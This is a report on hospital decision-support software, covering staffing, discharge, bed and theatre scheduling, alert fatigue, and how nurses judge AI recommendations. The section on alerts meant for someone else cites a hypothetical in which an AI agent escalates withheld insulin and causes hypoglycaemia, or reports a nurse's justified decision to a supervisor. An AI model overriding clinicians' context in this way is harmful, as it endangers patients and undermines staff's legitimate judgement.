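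*Delta Coverage* (Helm, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a second staffing system, at Indiana University Health, in which ten nurses could be sent to any of several hospitals in their region. About two weeks ahead, the software proposes which nurses should be on call, and each morning it proposes which of them should travel the next day. A programme manager moves the nurses, so the charge nurse on the receiving ward does not have to act on a recommendation.

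For a few weeks before the pilot, managers moved these nurses without using the software, and understaffing fell by 1.2%. The software was still producing recommendations in the background, and the researchers later calculated that following them would have cut understaffing by 9.4%. During the six-week pilot, which ran at six hospitals in May and June 2023, the estimated reduction was 17%.

These figures may overstate what was lost by not following the software, because the 9.4% assumes that every recommended move was possible, which the emergency department's experience makes doubtful. The estimated benefit of following the recommendations also varied between periods, from 4% in a test on old data and 5% in a five-month live test to 17% later, and differences in demand or in the programme's design may explain part of that rise. Helm and colleagues, who built the software, don't report how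 often the manager followed it. They could probably calculate the rate, since the system logs its inputs and outputs every time it runs. It keeps these logs because the hospital's databases may later overwrite the data needed to reconstruct what the software proposed.

There is even less evidence for rosters made weeks in advance. None of the four primary scheduling studies in the review by Rezapour-Nasrabad and Nasrollahi-Nasrabad measured how a system performed in routine use. A prototype described in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) would make acceptance easy to measure, because it proposes one shift change at a time, such as giving a nurse the day off when the forecast shows too many staff, and the planner accepts or declines each one. So far experts have evaluated it on a modified roster for 22 nurses with made-up names, so any acceptance rate from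 that evaluation would be weak evidence of how often planners on a real ward would accept its proposals.

### Assigning patients to nurses

The closest match to the charge nurse's core task is a tool used in infusion centres at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Infusion centres are outpatient clinics where patients receive drugs such as chemotherapy through a drip. A charge nurse can ask the software, made by LeanTaaS, to assign all of the day's patients or only the next one, and can then accept or reject the suggestion.

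TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers*, based on an interview with the nursing director Marisa Quinn, reports that staff have "largely implemented" the system's suggestions but gives no percentage. Quinn says staff might refuse a suggestion if, for example, a patient reacts unexpectedly to an infusion and needs more care than the system accounted for.

An acceptance rate also needs a clear denominator here. If a charge nurse asks for a plan covering 40 patients and changes four assignments, the rate is 90% when counted by assignment and 0% when counted by unchanged plan. If she instead asks for a recommendation only for the next patient, the rate would probably be different again, because by then she knows who is running late.

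In *How UCSF Health is driving fairer workload distribution in infusion centers*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, UCSF reports that three months into its pilot in one unit, workload balance had improved by 9% and productivity by 8%, and 75% of nurses reported better pacing. Neither account of the pilot mentions a comparison unit. Before the pilot, some of the busiest sites had let nurses pick their own patients, which had led to uneven workloads. Putting one person back in charge of assignments might have evened them out even without good advice from the software.

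### Discharge

The discharge forecasts at seven Connecticut hospitals, described in the previous section, belong to Hartford HealthCare. *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* (Siwicki, 2026) quotes Daniel Kombert, a medical executive there, as saying that almost 100% of admitted medical patients have a prediction within 24 hours. That figure does not show how many predictions staff looked at or how many changed a plan.

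Hartford has also worked on the second step. At first, staff had to open a separate program to see the predictions. After doctors complained, the hospital group put the predictions into the electronic record that doctors already use, which Kombert says significantly improved adoption. The staff who review each patient now compare the software's prediction with the discharge date set by the doctor. If the two differ, they discuss what is keeping the patient in the hospital.

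Acceptance is hard to define in such a meeting because the software predicts a discharge date without proposing how to meet it. The doctor might keep the original date while the charge nurse arranges a scan that would otherwise have delayed the discharge. For patients whose predicted date differed from the team's, the hospital could usefully report how often the team changed the plan and how often the patient left by the new date. Hartford has not published these rates.

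Hartford HealthCare has published results on length of stay. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare* reports that doctors began the administrative discharge process earlier with the tool, and that stays became 0.63 days shorter on average. Together, these findings are better evidence than the shorter stays alone, because the predictions could plausibly have changed when doctors began that process. But the size of the effect is uncertain. *Algorithm helps Hartford HealthCare drop hospital stays*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported a 7% drop that Kombert linked to the algorithm. In the article by Siwicki, he gives about 5% and credits a combination of the predictions, standard daily reviews, explicit discharge dates and a policy of keeping doctors on particular units. Hartford also helped create the company that built the tool, so it has a commercial interest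 in the result.

### Beds and operating rooms

Nobody appears to have published how often staff follow software that recommends a particular bed. *Impact of New Bed Assignment Information System* uses length of stay in the emergency department to evaluate a system that replaced phone calls between wards with a shared list of free and newly cleaned beds. Patients could wait less simply because staff find out sooner that a bed is clean, whether or not they follow the suggested order.

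Newer software may recommend moves that staff find less natural. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) estimates from hospital records that, for many types of patient, the harm from a crowded ward equals or exceeds the benefit of the right specialist ward. A system based on this finding would sometimes recommend placing a heart patient on a less crowded ward that normally takes other patients. Staff who are used to matching patients to wards by diagnosis might reject such recommendations more often. The study recommends staged validation before anyone deploys such a policy, so there is no record yet of how staff respond.

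Operating rooms have more systems in daily use. *Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares six months of manual scheduling at a hospital in Yinchuan, China, with six months of scheduling using software that follows fixed rules. The scheduler presses one button to assign rooms and another to assign nurses, then corrects the result. Daily scheduling time fell from seven hours to two. The remaining two hours included about half an hour checking the assignments, an hour changing complex cases, and half an hour fitting in emergencies.

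Schedulers spent an hour making changes, so they did not simply accept the output, but Liang and colleagues don't report how many assignments were changed. The hospital handled about 218 operations a day. An hour would allow for 30 changes (14% of operations) if each took two minutes, or six (under 3%) if each took ten.

In the study, 94.3% of operations had a nurse from the matching specialty group, up from 78.6%. This roughly measures how often the final schedule followed the software's own rule. The remaining 5.7% includes operations for which no suitable nurse was available, and may also include some for which a scheduler had a good reason to choose someone else.

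A rate from Yinchuan would also mean something different from the 17% in the American emergency department. In Yinchuan, an assignment stands unless the scheduler changes it, so doing nothing counts as agreement, whereas following the advice in the emergency department usually meant finding extra nurses by the next morning. The rate in Yinchuan would therefore probably be much higher even if staff trusted both systems equally.

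At Stanford Children's Hospital, the software is used earlier in the process, when schedulers book operations. It shows them how many beds surgery patients will need on each future day so that they can pick a less busy one. *The Design and Implementation of a Broadly Applicable Algorithm* (2022) compares periods before and after the launch in July 2020, when COVID-19 was also changing the number of patients. A scheduler who picks a quiet day may have followed the display or may just have found that the surgeon was free. Distinguishing the two would require a record of the options on screen at the time of booking.

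### Why staff don't act

In the American emergency department, the most common reported obstacle was a lack of nurses. Better forecasts or more trust in the software would not have filled those shifts. The department paid the same incentive however late it called nurses, so Hu and colleagues suggest paying more for shorter notice. Earlier recommendations might also help, though they would be less accurate.

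The reasons staff report for not following a recommendation may not be fully reliable. It is easier to tell a manager "Could not find enough nurses" than "I didn't believe the forecast", and a leader who doubts the forecast might stop looking for nurses after two phone calls. Staff also use the reporting links to explain decisions that may have had several causes.

Disagreement is hard to measure for the same reason. Explicit refusals were rare in the study of older patients, but 28% of the antibiotic recommendations failed because the prescriber did not accept them. For operational advice, staff in both the emergency department overrides and Quinn's example from UCSF thought they had information the software lacked.

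Recommendations often arrive when the person with the authority to act on them is unavailable. The 18 antibiotic recommendations that lapsed because a prescriber was away needed that prescriber's order, so no one else could carry them out. A discharge prompt can lapse in the same way while the doctor is in surgery, and the log may look as if the charge nurse ignored it. No published study of operational recommendations seems to count such cases separately.

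Some messages are useless because staff have already acted. The ventilation system checked for treatment before sending an alert, which avoided an estimated 1,812 messages. A discharge system could similarly check whether the pharmacy already has the prescription. Such checks could lower the apparent acceptance rate, because they remove messages that staff would seem to have followed.

Staff are probably also less likely to follow a recommendation that requires a bigger change. Clinicians followed 65% of the ventilation recommendations when the patient was already on the computerised treatment protocol, but only 14% of the recommendations to start it. A similar difference in hospital operations might be between changing the order of two bed moves and opening a closed section of the ward. However, the comparison wasn't randomised, and clinicians who had never started the protocol may have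 had good reasons.

### What a randomised or staggered rollout would add

To find out how many actions its software's recommendations cause, a hospital needs to know what staff would have done without them. One way is to have the software generate every recommendation but display only a random half. Suppose staff make the recommended move in 50% of cases when they see the recommendation and in 38% when they don't. The acceptance rate in the log would be 50%, but displaying the recommendations would have caused only 12 additional moves per 100 displayed.

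The same experiment can estimate what those moves achieved. If patients wait six minutes less on average when the software displays its proposal, and the display affects waiting only through the proposed moves, then each additional move saves

6 / 0.12 = 50 minutes.

This is an *instrumental variables* estimate. It applies only to the moves that staff made because of the display, so it doesn't show what would happen if a hospital forced staff to follow every proposal. It also assumes that the display affects waits only through moves, which can fail. For example, a warning that a ward is filling up might lead the charge nurse to call the pharmacy instead of moving anyone, and that call could also shorten waits.

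*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) reports a field use of this type of analysis outside hospital wards. Software recommended how to divide medicines among health facilities, and district managers were free to override it. The researchers collected the allocation documents, checked them against invoices and measured how far the allocations were, on average, from the recommendations. Compliance was generally very high, though slightly lower in two of the five districts. Among those who complied because they had the system, consumption of the medicines rose by an estimated 37%. Measuring distance would also suit nurse staffing, because staff can partly follow a recommendation, for example by finding two of three recommended nurses.

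Randomising single proposals works badly when they compete for the same staff. If the software shows a proposal to move a nurse from ward A to ward B, ward A becomes part of the experiment too, even if that was not intended. A hospital can reduce this problem by randomising whole days, turning the software on or off for every ward at once. A group of hospitals can instead introduce the software in random order and compare sites that have it with sites still waiting. Comparing sites this way would have helped in the emergency department study, where the season changed from spring to summer while the nursing workforce shrank. Hu and colleagues had no comparable department to use as a control.

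Hartford made several changes at once, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the predictions. A cleaner test would first introduce the daily reviews and explicit discharge dates on every unit, then add the predictions one unit at a time in random order. Staff would record the doctor's discharge date before seeing the prediction, and choose a short reason whenever they kept a date that differed from it.

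## Why do staff stop responding to alerts?

*Alert fatigue* occurs when people respond less to alerts after receiving many that were false, repeated or useless. Staff may stop responding because they have learned to distrust the system, are too busy, or learn nothing new from the alerts. The cause matters because better software may restore trust but won't give a nurse more time, and staff who ignore useless alerts are behaving sensibly. Most of the evidence comes from clinical alerts and bedside alarms, and only some of it applies to alerts about beds and staffing.

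### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a system watches for patients who are about to get much worse, and this happens in 5% of *patient-shifts* (one patient during one shift). Its *sensitivity* is 80%, which means that it flags 80% of those cases. Its *specificity* is 90%, which means that it sends no alert in 90% of the others. In 1,000 patient-shifts there are 50 such cases, so the system sends 40 true alerts and misses 10 patients. It also sends false alerts for 10% of the other 950, which makes 95. The positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that turn out to be true, is

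40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

The hypothetical 20-patient ward would therefore get 2.7 alerts per shift, 1.9 of them false. The share of alerts that are true can fall further even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Per 1,000 patient-shifts | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, event in 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| One system, event in 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Three systems, same event in 5% (patients flagged at least once) | 50 | 257 | 16% |
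| Three systems, three different events, each in 5% | 120 | 285 | 30% |

The row for three systems watching the same event assumes their errors are independent. In practice they would use many of the same vital signs and often be wrong about the same patients, so the actual figure would probably be between 16% and 30%. When the systems watch for different events, the share of true alerts doesn't change, but the ward gets about eight alerts per shift instead of three.

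Repeated checks on the same patient also add false alerts. *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration in Patients Hospitalized* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports on a system that sent alerts to charge nurses' pagers at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. The alert threshold had a specificity of 97.6% when it was chosen, using old data with one 24-hour window per patient. On the wards, the software calculated a new score whenever new data arrived, and any one of a patient's scores could trigger an alert. Specificity fell to 89.6%, and only 15% of the patients flagged went on to intensive care.

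The figures in the trial imply about 1.6 pages per ward per day. A charge nurse who worked three 12-hour shifts a week would have received about ten pages a month, and only about one of the patients they flagged would have gone to intensive care. The median alert came 25.5 hours before the transfer, so a correct alert would often have looked false by the end of her shift, and she might not have learned of the transfer.

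### Distrust, overload and reasonable refusal

Nurses say that false alerts have made them less responsive. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey in São Paulo, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians agreed that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response. National Nurses United (2024), an American union that campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, quotes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento: "Everybody on my unit knows the sepsis warning system is not helpful." She says it flags patients who almost certainly don't have sepsis and never went off for some patients she sent to intensive care. These accounts show that staff distrust the alerts, but they don't show how much staff's response would improve if the alerts were more accurate.

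Staff who distrust alerts can also come to override them out of habit. Prescribers override some kinds of drug alert more than 90% of the time, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that habitual overriding can lead them to miss true alerts.

Too many alerts could make staff respond less, even if every alert were true. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites older research by Ancker and colleagues, who found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per patient visit rose. Newer monitoring devices have the same problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mostly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some staff ignored the alarms or switched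 them off.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia and found that "alert fatigue" covers several experiences (*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, 2026). Some doctors didn't notice an alert at all. Others recognised it by its colour or title and dismissed it unread, which one compared to "whack-a-mole". Others read every alert and found the effort tiring. A hospital that measures fatigue by counting fast dismissals would miss the doctors who read everything and would wrongly count some who dismissed an alert quickly but still found it a useful prompt.

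Some alerts also arrive at the wrong time. One doctor described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting an unrelated request to update the resuscitation plan, though the request may have been correct.

Staff may also have good reason not to act on an alert. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025) argues that a warning score must add to what is already clinically evident, and that staff must be able to act on it. According to *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024), Stanford Hospital's deterioration software originally sent its alert when the patient was already getting worse. Staff didn't find this very helpful, and the hospital then adjusted the software to predict the decline earlier. National Nurses United cites a study of a widely used sepsis system that missed over 67% of cases and tended to flag sepsis long after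 clinicians had suspected it and acted.

A low response rate doesn't necessarily mean that staff are inattentive or consider the alerts worthless. An older survey, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), covered 56 nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit with private rooms. Only 23% said they went straight to the room after a critical alarm, although the nurses thought most such alarms were clinically relevant. The nurses first looked at a handheld device and considered what they knew about the baby. They usually didn't respond to the less urgent yellow alarms, but wanted to keep them.

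*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) makes the same point about overrides, which can reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. A hospital could partly separate the causes by looking at which alerts staff ignore. If distrust is the main cause, staff are likely to respond least to the alerts that have been wrong most often, and to start responding again only slowly after the software improves. If they are overloaded, they are likely to respond less on busy shifts, even to reliable alerts. If they have good reasons to ignore alerts, the ignored alerts should mostly concern patients already getting the right care.

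### What happens after a deterioration alert

In the St. Louis trial, the researchers randomly chose four wards to receive the pages, while the software recorded alerts for another four without sending them. Charge nurses were told to assess each flagged patient and call the doctor, or the rapid response team if the patient was already much worse. On the paged wards, 16% of flagged patients went to intensive care and 11% died, compared with 14% and 10% on the other wards. Neither difference was significant.

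Those outcomes don't show whether charge nurses ignored the pages or made the calls to no effect. Bailey and colleagues suggest that phone calls may not have been enough without a specific, effective treatment. An earlier sepsis alert at the same hospital had led staff to use more antibiotics, fluids and tests, perhaps because the next step was clearer. A later trial there, *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, sent alerts straight to the rapid response team, but the share of patients who went to intensive care was still almost the same (17.8% versus 18.2%). So the problem was probably not just that charge nurses were too busy or too sceptical.

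*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports one of the few direct figures on how often staff respond to alerts. At a Korean hospital where reviewing flagged patients was optional, staff reassessed or treated 48% of 2,906 flagged patients within 24 hours. Of the patients they reassessed or treated, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the other flagged patients. But staff chose whom to reassess, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Some of the reassessed patients might also have received the same care without an alert.

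Taken together, trials show no clear benefit from deterioration alerts as a class. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*. For systems that use a predictive model, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care (95% interval 0.61 to 2.31), so the trials are compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The evidence on sepsis is similarly uncertain. In two emergency department trials, one of which also sent the alert to a pharmacist, the time to antibiotics was 0.89 times as long with an alert as without one (interval 0.51 to 1.56). Yin and colleagues note that an accurate alert can fail if it changes no decision, if nobody is clearly responsible for acting, or if it arrives after staff have recognised the problem.

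Two systems with better results made it easier for nurses and doctors to share a concern. Stanford's alert goes to the patient's nurse and doctor at the same time and is meant to start a conversation between them. In tests on earlier data, only about 20% of flagged patients got worse within 6 to 18 hours. To measure the alert's effect, the hospital compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be similar except for the alert. Armitage reports a 10.4% decrease in emergencies and intensive care transfers among 963 such patients. This method can't show whether the alert helped patients with much higher scores, whose condition may already have been obvious.

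The other system, CONCERN, uses nurses' charting. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to take measurements more often and at unusual times. The software turns these patterns into an hourly risk score, which makes the nurse's concern visible to the whole care team, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. A doctor looking after patients on three wards is more likely to learn something from the score than the nurse, who may already know what it shows.

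The CONCERN trial included 60,893 patients and randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals to use the score or continue as usual. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) reports that the risk of death was 35.6% lower after adjustment. Rossetti led the trial and is an inventor on a patent application for the technology. Columbia first announced that patients also went home more than half a day sooner, but Yin and colleagues report a corrected estimate of a stay about 4% shorter.

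The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed fewer unplanned transfers to intensive care as a goal, but patients on CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to be transferred. Since fewer of them died, staff may well have been acting sooner on patients who needed intensive care. This is indirect evidence that staff responded to the score, though it doesn't show how often they looked at it or ignored it.

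Slow responses may have contributed to deaths. Among 54 patients whose score had risen in the 48 hours before an unplanned transfer, Rossetti found that each hour of delay was associated with 28% higher odds of death. The sample is small, and the delay itself may explain only part of the increase, because patients whose illness is hard to diagnose may both wait longer and die more often.

### Fall alerts

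A fall alert allows much less time. Emory Healthcare, an American hospital group, tested a sensor that recognises movements patients make before getting out of bed. Deepak Gaddipati, founder of the company that makes it, estimates that it gives 30 to 60 seconds' warning for some patients. If the nearest nurse needs two minutes to finish with another patient, she will arrive too late to help, even if she trusts the alert.

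Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals after a pilot reported* (2026) describes fewer falls and injuries in the pilot unit but doesn't give the size of the drop. Emory ran the pilot as a quality-improvement project in a single unit and refined how nurses worked with the sensor during it, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the sensor and how much from the new routines. The share of false alerts would also be hard to measure, because when a nurse responds and the patient doesn't fall, the alert may have prevented a fall or may have been unnecessary.

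### What carries over to a late discharge

An alert about a late discharge is much more likely to be true, because late discharges are common. If 40% of planned discharges run late, a system with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity sends 320 true alerts and 60 false ones per 1,000 discharges, a positive predictive value of 84%. A charge nurse who ignores such an alert probably believes it, but she may already know that the patient is waiting for medicines or have no way to speed up the pharmacy. The evidence on reasonable refusal therefore probably applies better to these alerts than the evidence on distrust.

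Operational alerts can also cause overload, since a message about a bed takes attention just as a message about blood pressure does. They compete with clinical alerts for that attention, so if a hospital adds ten discharge alerts a day to a charge nurse's phone, she may respond less to the deterioration alerts on the same phone. An evaluation that measured only discharge times would miss this effect.

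Some of the junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed had started paying attention to alerts again after making an error, though the habit of dismissing them tended to return. A charge nurse who ignores a discharge alert gets no such correction, because she is unlikely to find out that the alert mattered. The result is usually a longer wait for a patient in the emergency department, whom she may never meet. She may also be right to leave the alert until later if one of her own patients is getting worse.

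### Alerts meant for someone else

Many alerts reach charge nurses because another nurse didn't answer them, as with HCA's sepsis calls. *Implementation and experience of an innovative smart patient care system* describes software that sends an alarm to the assigned nurse, then to the nursing station if nobody responds within 20 seconds.

This can leave the charge nurse with a higher share of false alerts than anyone else. Suppose that, of the 40 true and 95 false alerts above, bedside nurses answer 90% of the true ones, because those patients look ill, but only 40% of the false ones. The charge nurse then gets the unanswered alerts, 4 true and 57 false. Under 7% of her alerts are true, compared with 30% of the bedside nurses' alerts. She has good reason to stop trusting hers, yet the four true ones are the most important because nobody has acted on them. If the bedside nurses instead miss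 alerts at random because they are busy, 30% of the charge nurse's alerts are true, the same as theirs.

Following up on alerts also takes time. E.C. Mitchell, a Californian intensive care nurse on his hospital's rapid response team, told National Nurses United that he could spend close to an hour on false alerts, because he had to call the doctor and they both had to write a report. He said he found the really sick patients by asking nurses whether they had any concerns. If a charge nurse makes urgent decisions as often as the Finnish charge nurses did, spending an hour this way would delay about seven of them.

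Escalation can also undo a sensible refusal. In a hypothetical example from Rossetti, a patient's meal is late, so the nurse holds back the insulin and offers crackers. An AI agent assigned to shorten hospital stays detects only that the insulin wasn't given, and recommends that a junior doctor give it. The doctor does, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low. A similar agent might report to the house supervisor that a charge nurse ignored a discharge recommendation, when she had kept the patient because there was nobody at home to help.

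However, some clinical alerts are more useful to the charge nurse than to the bedside nurse. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert, in which charge nurses and bedside nurses used the risk information to monitor and assign patients. The bedside nurse may already know that her patient is very ill, but the charge nurse may not know this when assigning her a fifth patient.

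### Fewer alerts and more missed events

The simplest remedy is to raise the alert threshold. If this lowers sensitivity from 80% to 60% and raises specificity from 90% to 97%, the system sends 30 true alerts and about 29 false ones per 1,000 patient-shifts. The total number of alerts falls by more than half and the positive predictive value rises to 51%, but the number of missed patients doubles from 10 to 20.

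Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how staff respond, which the cost-based threshold rule does not account for. If staff acted on half of the alerts before the change, they reached 20 of the 40 patients correctly flagged. After the change, only 30 patients are correctly flagged, so staff must act on two-thirds of the alerts to reach 20. If they act on more than two-thirds, the less sensitive system helps more patients.

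The St. Louis trial shows that limiting the number of alerts isn't enough by itself. Bailey and colleagues set their threshold to produce one or two alerts per ward per day, but the system then missed 512 of the 870 patients who went to intensive care, and outcomes didn't improve. The warning scores that many hospitals already use often detect fewer than 25% of events, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026), so there may be even less room to raise their thresholds. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the software company AITRICS, also set a cutoff based on the workload that alarms create in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*.

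A better model can reduce false alerts without missing more patients. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, describes a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours but triggers an alarm only at 125. He suggests that software combining the trend with the nurse's notes could detect the problem earlier.

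Removing repeat alerts has less of a downside. Flagged patients in St. Louis triggered 1.8 alerts each on average, so sending only the first would have cut the number of alerts by about 44% without leaving out any flagged patient. But a charge nurse who missed the first page would not have received another, and staff would not have been alerted if a patient got worse again. A compromise is to repeat the alert only if nobody has answered or the score has risen substantially.

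Bundling combines several messages into one. A junior doctor in Australia wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, instead of having to keep checking. But a dangerous potassium result might then be held back until a slower test was finished. An hourly list of late discharges would delay each message by 30 minutes on average. That delay is often acceptable when the fix takes three hours, but it would make an hourly list useless for falls.

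Better routing sends each alert to someone who can act on it. Software can use the roster to send a nurse only her own patients' alarms, but this requires an accurate roster and a backup for when she is busy. Sending every alert to two people gives some protection against missed alerts, though each may assume the other has dealt with it. If the pharmacy is holding up a discharge, the first message should probably go to the pharmacist, and the charge nurse should hear about it only if the delay affects a bed she needs.

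Hospitals can also help staff respond to the alerts that remain. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), almost all the intensive care nurses interviewed said they had no formal written rules for managing alarms, and one had never learned what the ventilator alarm sounded like. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses received a manual. A manual doesn't remove any alerts, so it doesn't add missed events, but more than half of the responses were still ineffective.

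Finally, hospitals can retire alerts that nobody uses. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that one large academic centre sent an average of 48 alerts per admission, and that reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number by 75%, to 12 per admission. Only about 4 of the original 48 were significant, so even if the hospital kept all 4, two-thirds of the remaining alerts would still be insignificant. If it removed one of the 4 by mistake, it would lose a quarter of the useful alerts.

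The neonatal nurses' wish to keep their yellow alarms suggests that a low response rate is a poor reason to retire an alert. A safer test is to hide the alert on randomly chosen days. For example, if patients wait no longer for a bed on days when a late-discharge alert is hidden, and the trial has run long enough to detect a meaningful difference, the charge nurse can do without that alert.

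## Can nurses tell good recommendations from bad ones?

Nurses usually reject recommendations that are obviously bad, but they often follow bad ones that look plausible. In a simulated labour ward, nurses and doctors accepted 90% of good proposals about rooms and staff and 12% of bad ones. However, much of the bad advice was impossible to carry out. When nurses and nursing students saw wrong predictions that looked just like right ones, their judgement was much worse than without any software.

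*Overreliance*, or automation bias, means following a system more than its quality in that case warrants. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two forms: acting on incorrect advice, and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a charge nurse might move a patient to an unsuitable bed because the software proposed it, or fail to check on a crowded area because the display shows it in green.

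Staff can also rely on a system too little. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, argue that in that field this is a bigger problem than relying on it too much. A test of nurses' judgement therefore has to include good recommendations as well as bad ones, because a nurse who rejected everything would get a perfect score on a test with only bad ones.

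### A labour ward as a mathematical problem

The experiment closest to a charge nurse's work came from a project with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. On the hospital's labour and delivery floor, a resource nurse does the charge nurse's job. She also finds technicians for operations and can delay or cancel planned inductions and caesareans if the floor gets too busy.

Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem. Each patient is a task, and the stages of labour are steps that must happen in order. A nurse can generally care for two patients at once, but only one if that patient is pushing or in the operating room. If *G* is the amount of a nurse's capacity that a patient needs at a given minute, then for every nurse and every minute

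Σ *G* ≤ 2,

where the sum runs over all of her patients. A patient who is pushing uses up both units. Each room can hold only one patient at a time, and further constraints limit how long each stage can last.

Nobody knows exactly how long a stage of labour will take or how many unscheduled patients will arrive, so a plan that works at 10:00 may fail at 10:20 if two patients start pushing at once.

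The problem is also far too large to solve exactly while patients wait. For about ten nurses, 20 rooms, 20 patients and a 12-hour shift planned minute by minute, a complete search could in the worst case involve more than 2^1,000,000 possibilities. Good optimisation software skips most of them, but it needs guidance on where to search and a formula for comparing plans, and experienced staff often find it hard to describe how they decide.

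### Learning from the options nurses turned down

Gombolay and colleagues instead trained their software on experienced nurses' choices. Seven resource nurses played a simulation of the floor for two and a half hours in total, which covered 60 hours of simulated time and produced more than 3,013 decisions.

The software learns from both the option the resource nurse chose and the options she passed over. Suppose a patient arrives and three nurses could take her. Nurse A has no patients, nurse B has one, and nurse C has one who will soon be pushing. The resource nurse picks A. The software stores this as two comparisons, A over B and A over C, and describes each by the differences between the two options, such as "one patient fewer". It also stores both in reverse, as examples of what the resource nurse did not prefer, so this one decision gives it four examples to learn from.

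From these examples, the software builds a *decision tree*, a model that reaches its prediction through a series of simple questions. The tree estimates *f*(*i*, *j*), the chance that an experienced nurse would choose option *i* over option *j*. For a new decision, the software adds up each option's estimates against all the alternatives and recommends the option with the highest total:

*i*\* = argmax Σ *f*(*i*, *j*).

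If A scores 0.8 against B and 0.9 against C, its total is 1.7. If B scores 0.2 against A and 0.7 against C, its total is 0.9, and C's total is then 0.4. The software recommends A because it has the highest total. To produce bad advice for the experiment, the researchers instead chose the option with the lowest total, which here is C.

On artificial scheduling problems, the method averaged at least 90% accuracy after training on only 15 example schedules, even though the simulated expert who produced them chose wrongly 20% of the time.

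But a "good" recommendation here is only one that experienced colleagues would probably have made. The experiment didn't measure whether such recommendations led to shorter waits or safer births. When nurses accept them, it mainly shows that the software has learned the ward's habits. Nurses might well be less willing to accept a proposal that breaks with those habits, even if it is better for patients.

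### Seventeen people on a simulated ward

*Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (Shah, Golen and colleagues, 2016) tested this kind of advice on 17 nurses and physicians. Each participant ran the simulated ward in four ten-minute trials. The advice came from either a robot or a computer and was either good or bad.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals | 264 (90%) | 30 (10%) | 294 |
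| Bad proposals | 35 (12%) | 256 (88%) | 291 |

Participants made mistakes about as often with the robot as with the computer. Gombolay and colleagues report similar results from 15 labour nurses, who accepted 114 of 129 good proposals and 15 of 127 bad ones. In that test, the software proposed a ward, a bed and a nurse for each new patient who arrived, and carried out the proposal if the participant agreed. None of the 15 had helped to train the software. But the two reports describe the same simulation and may share participants, so the second may not be independent confirmation.

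These are impressive results, but the bad advice was unusually easy to spot because much of it was plainly infeasible, such as a proposal to put a patient in an occupied bed. Gombolay and colleagues chose at random between infeasible proposals and ones that were feasible but poor. If half of the 291 bad proposals in the larger test were infeasible and participants rejected all of those, they accepted 35 of the roughly 145 others, or 24%, which is twice the overall rate for bad proposals.

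Even the feasible bad proposals were the worst the software could find, such as giving a new patient to the busiest nurse. Software on a real ward is more likely to recommend the second-best option, or one that would be right if a single fact were different.

Within each trial, the advice was also either all good or all bad, so after one absurd proposal a participant had reason to distrust the rest without examining them. A charge nurse can't spot a bad proposal this way when it follows nine good ones from the same system.

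When the advice came from a computer, participants accepted bad advice more often after a spell of good advice, with the rate rising from 6.7% to 26.7%. With so few participants, the size of the increase is very uncertain, but the direction is worrying because a system worth buying will give good advice most of the time. Participants seemed to adjust better when the advice came from the robot.

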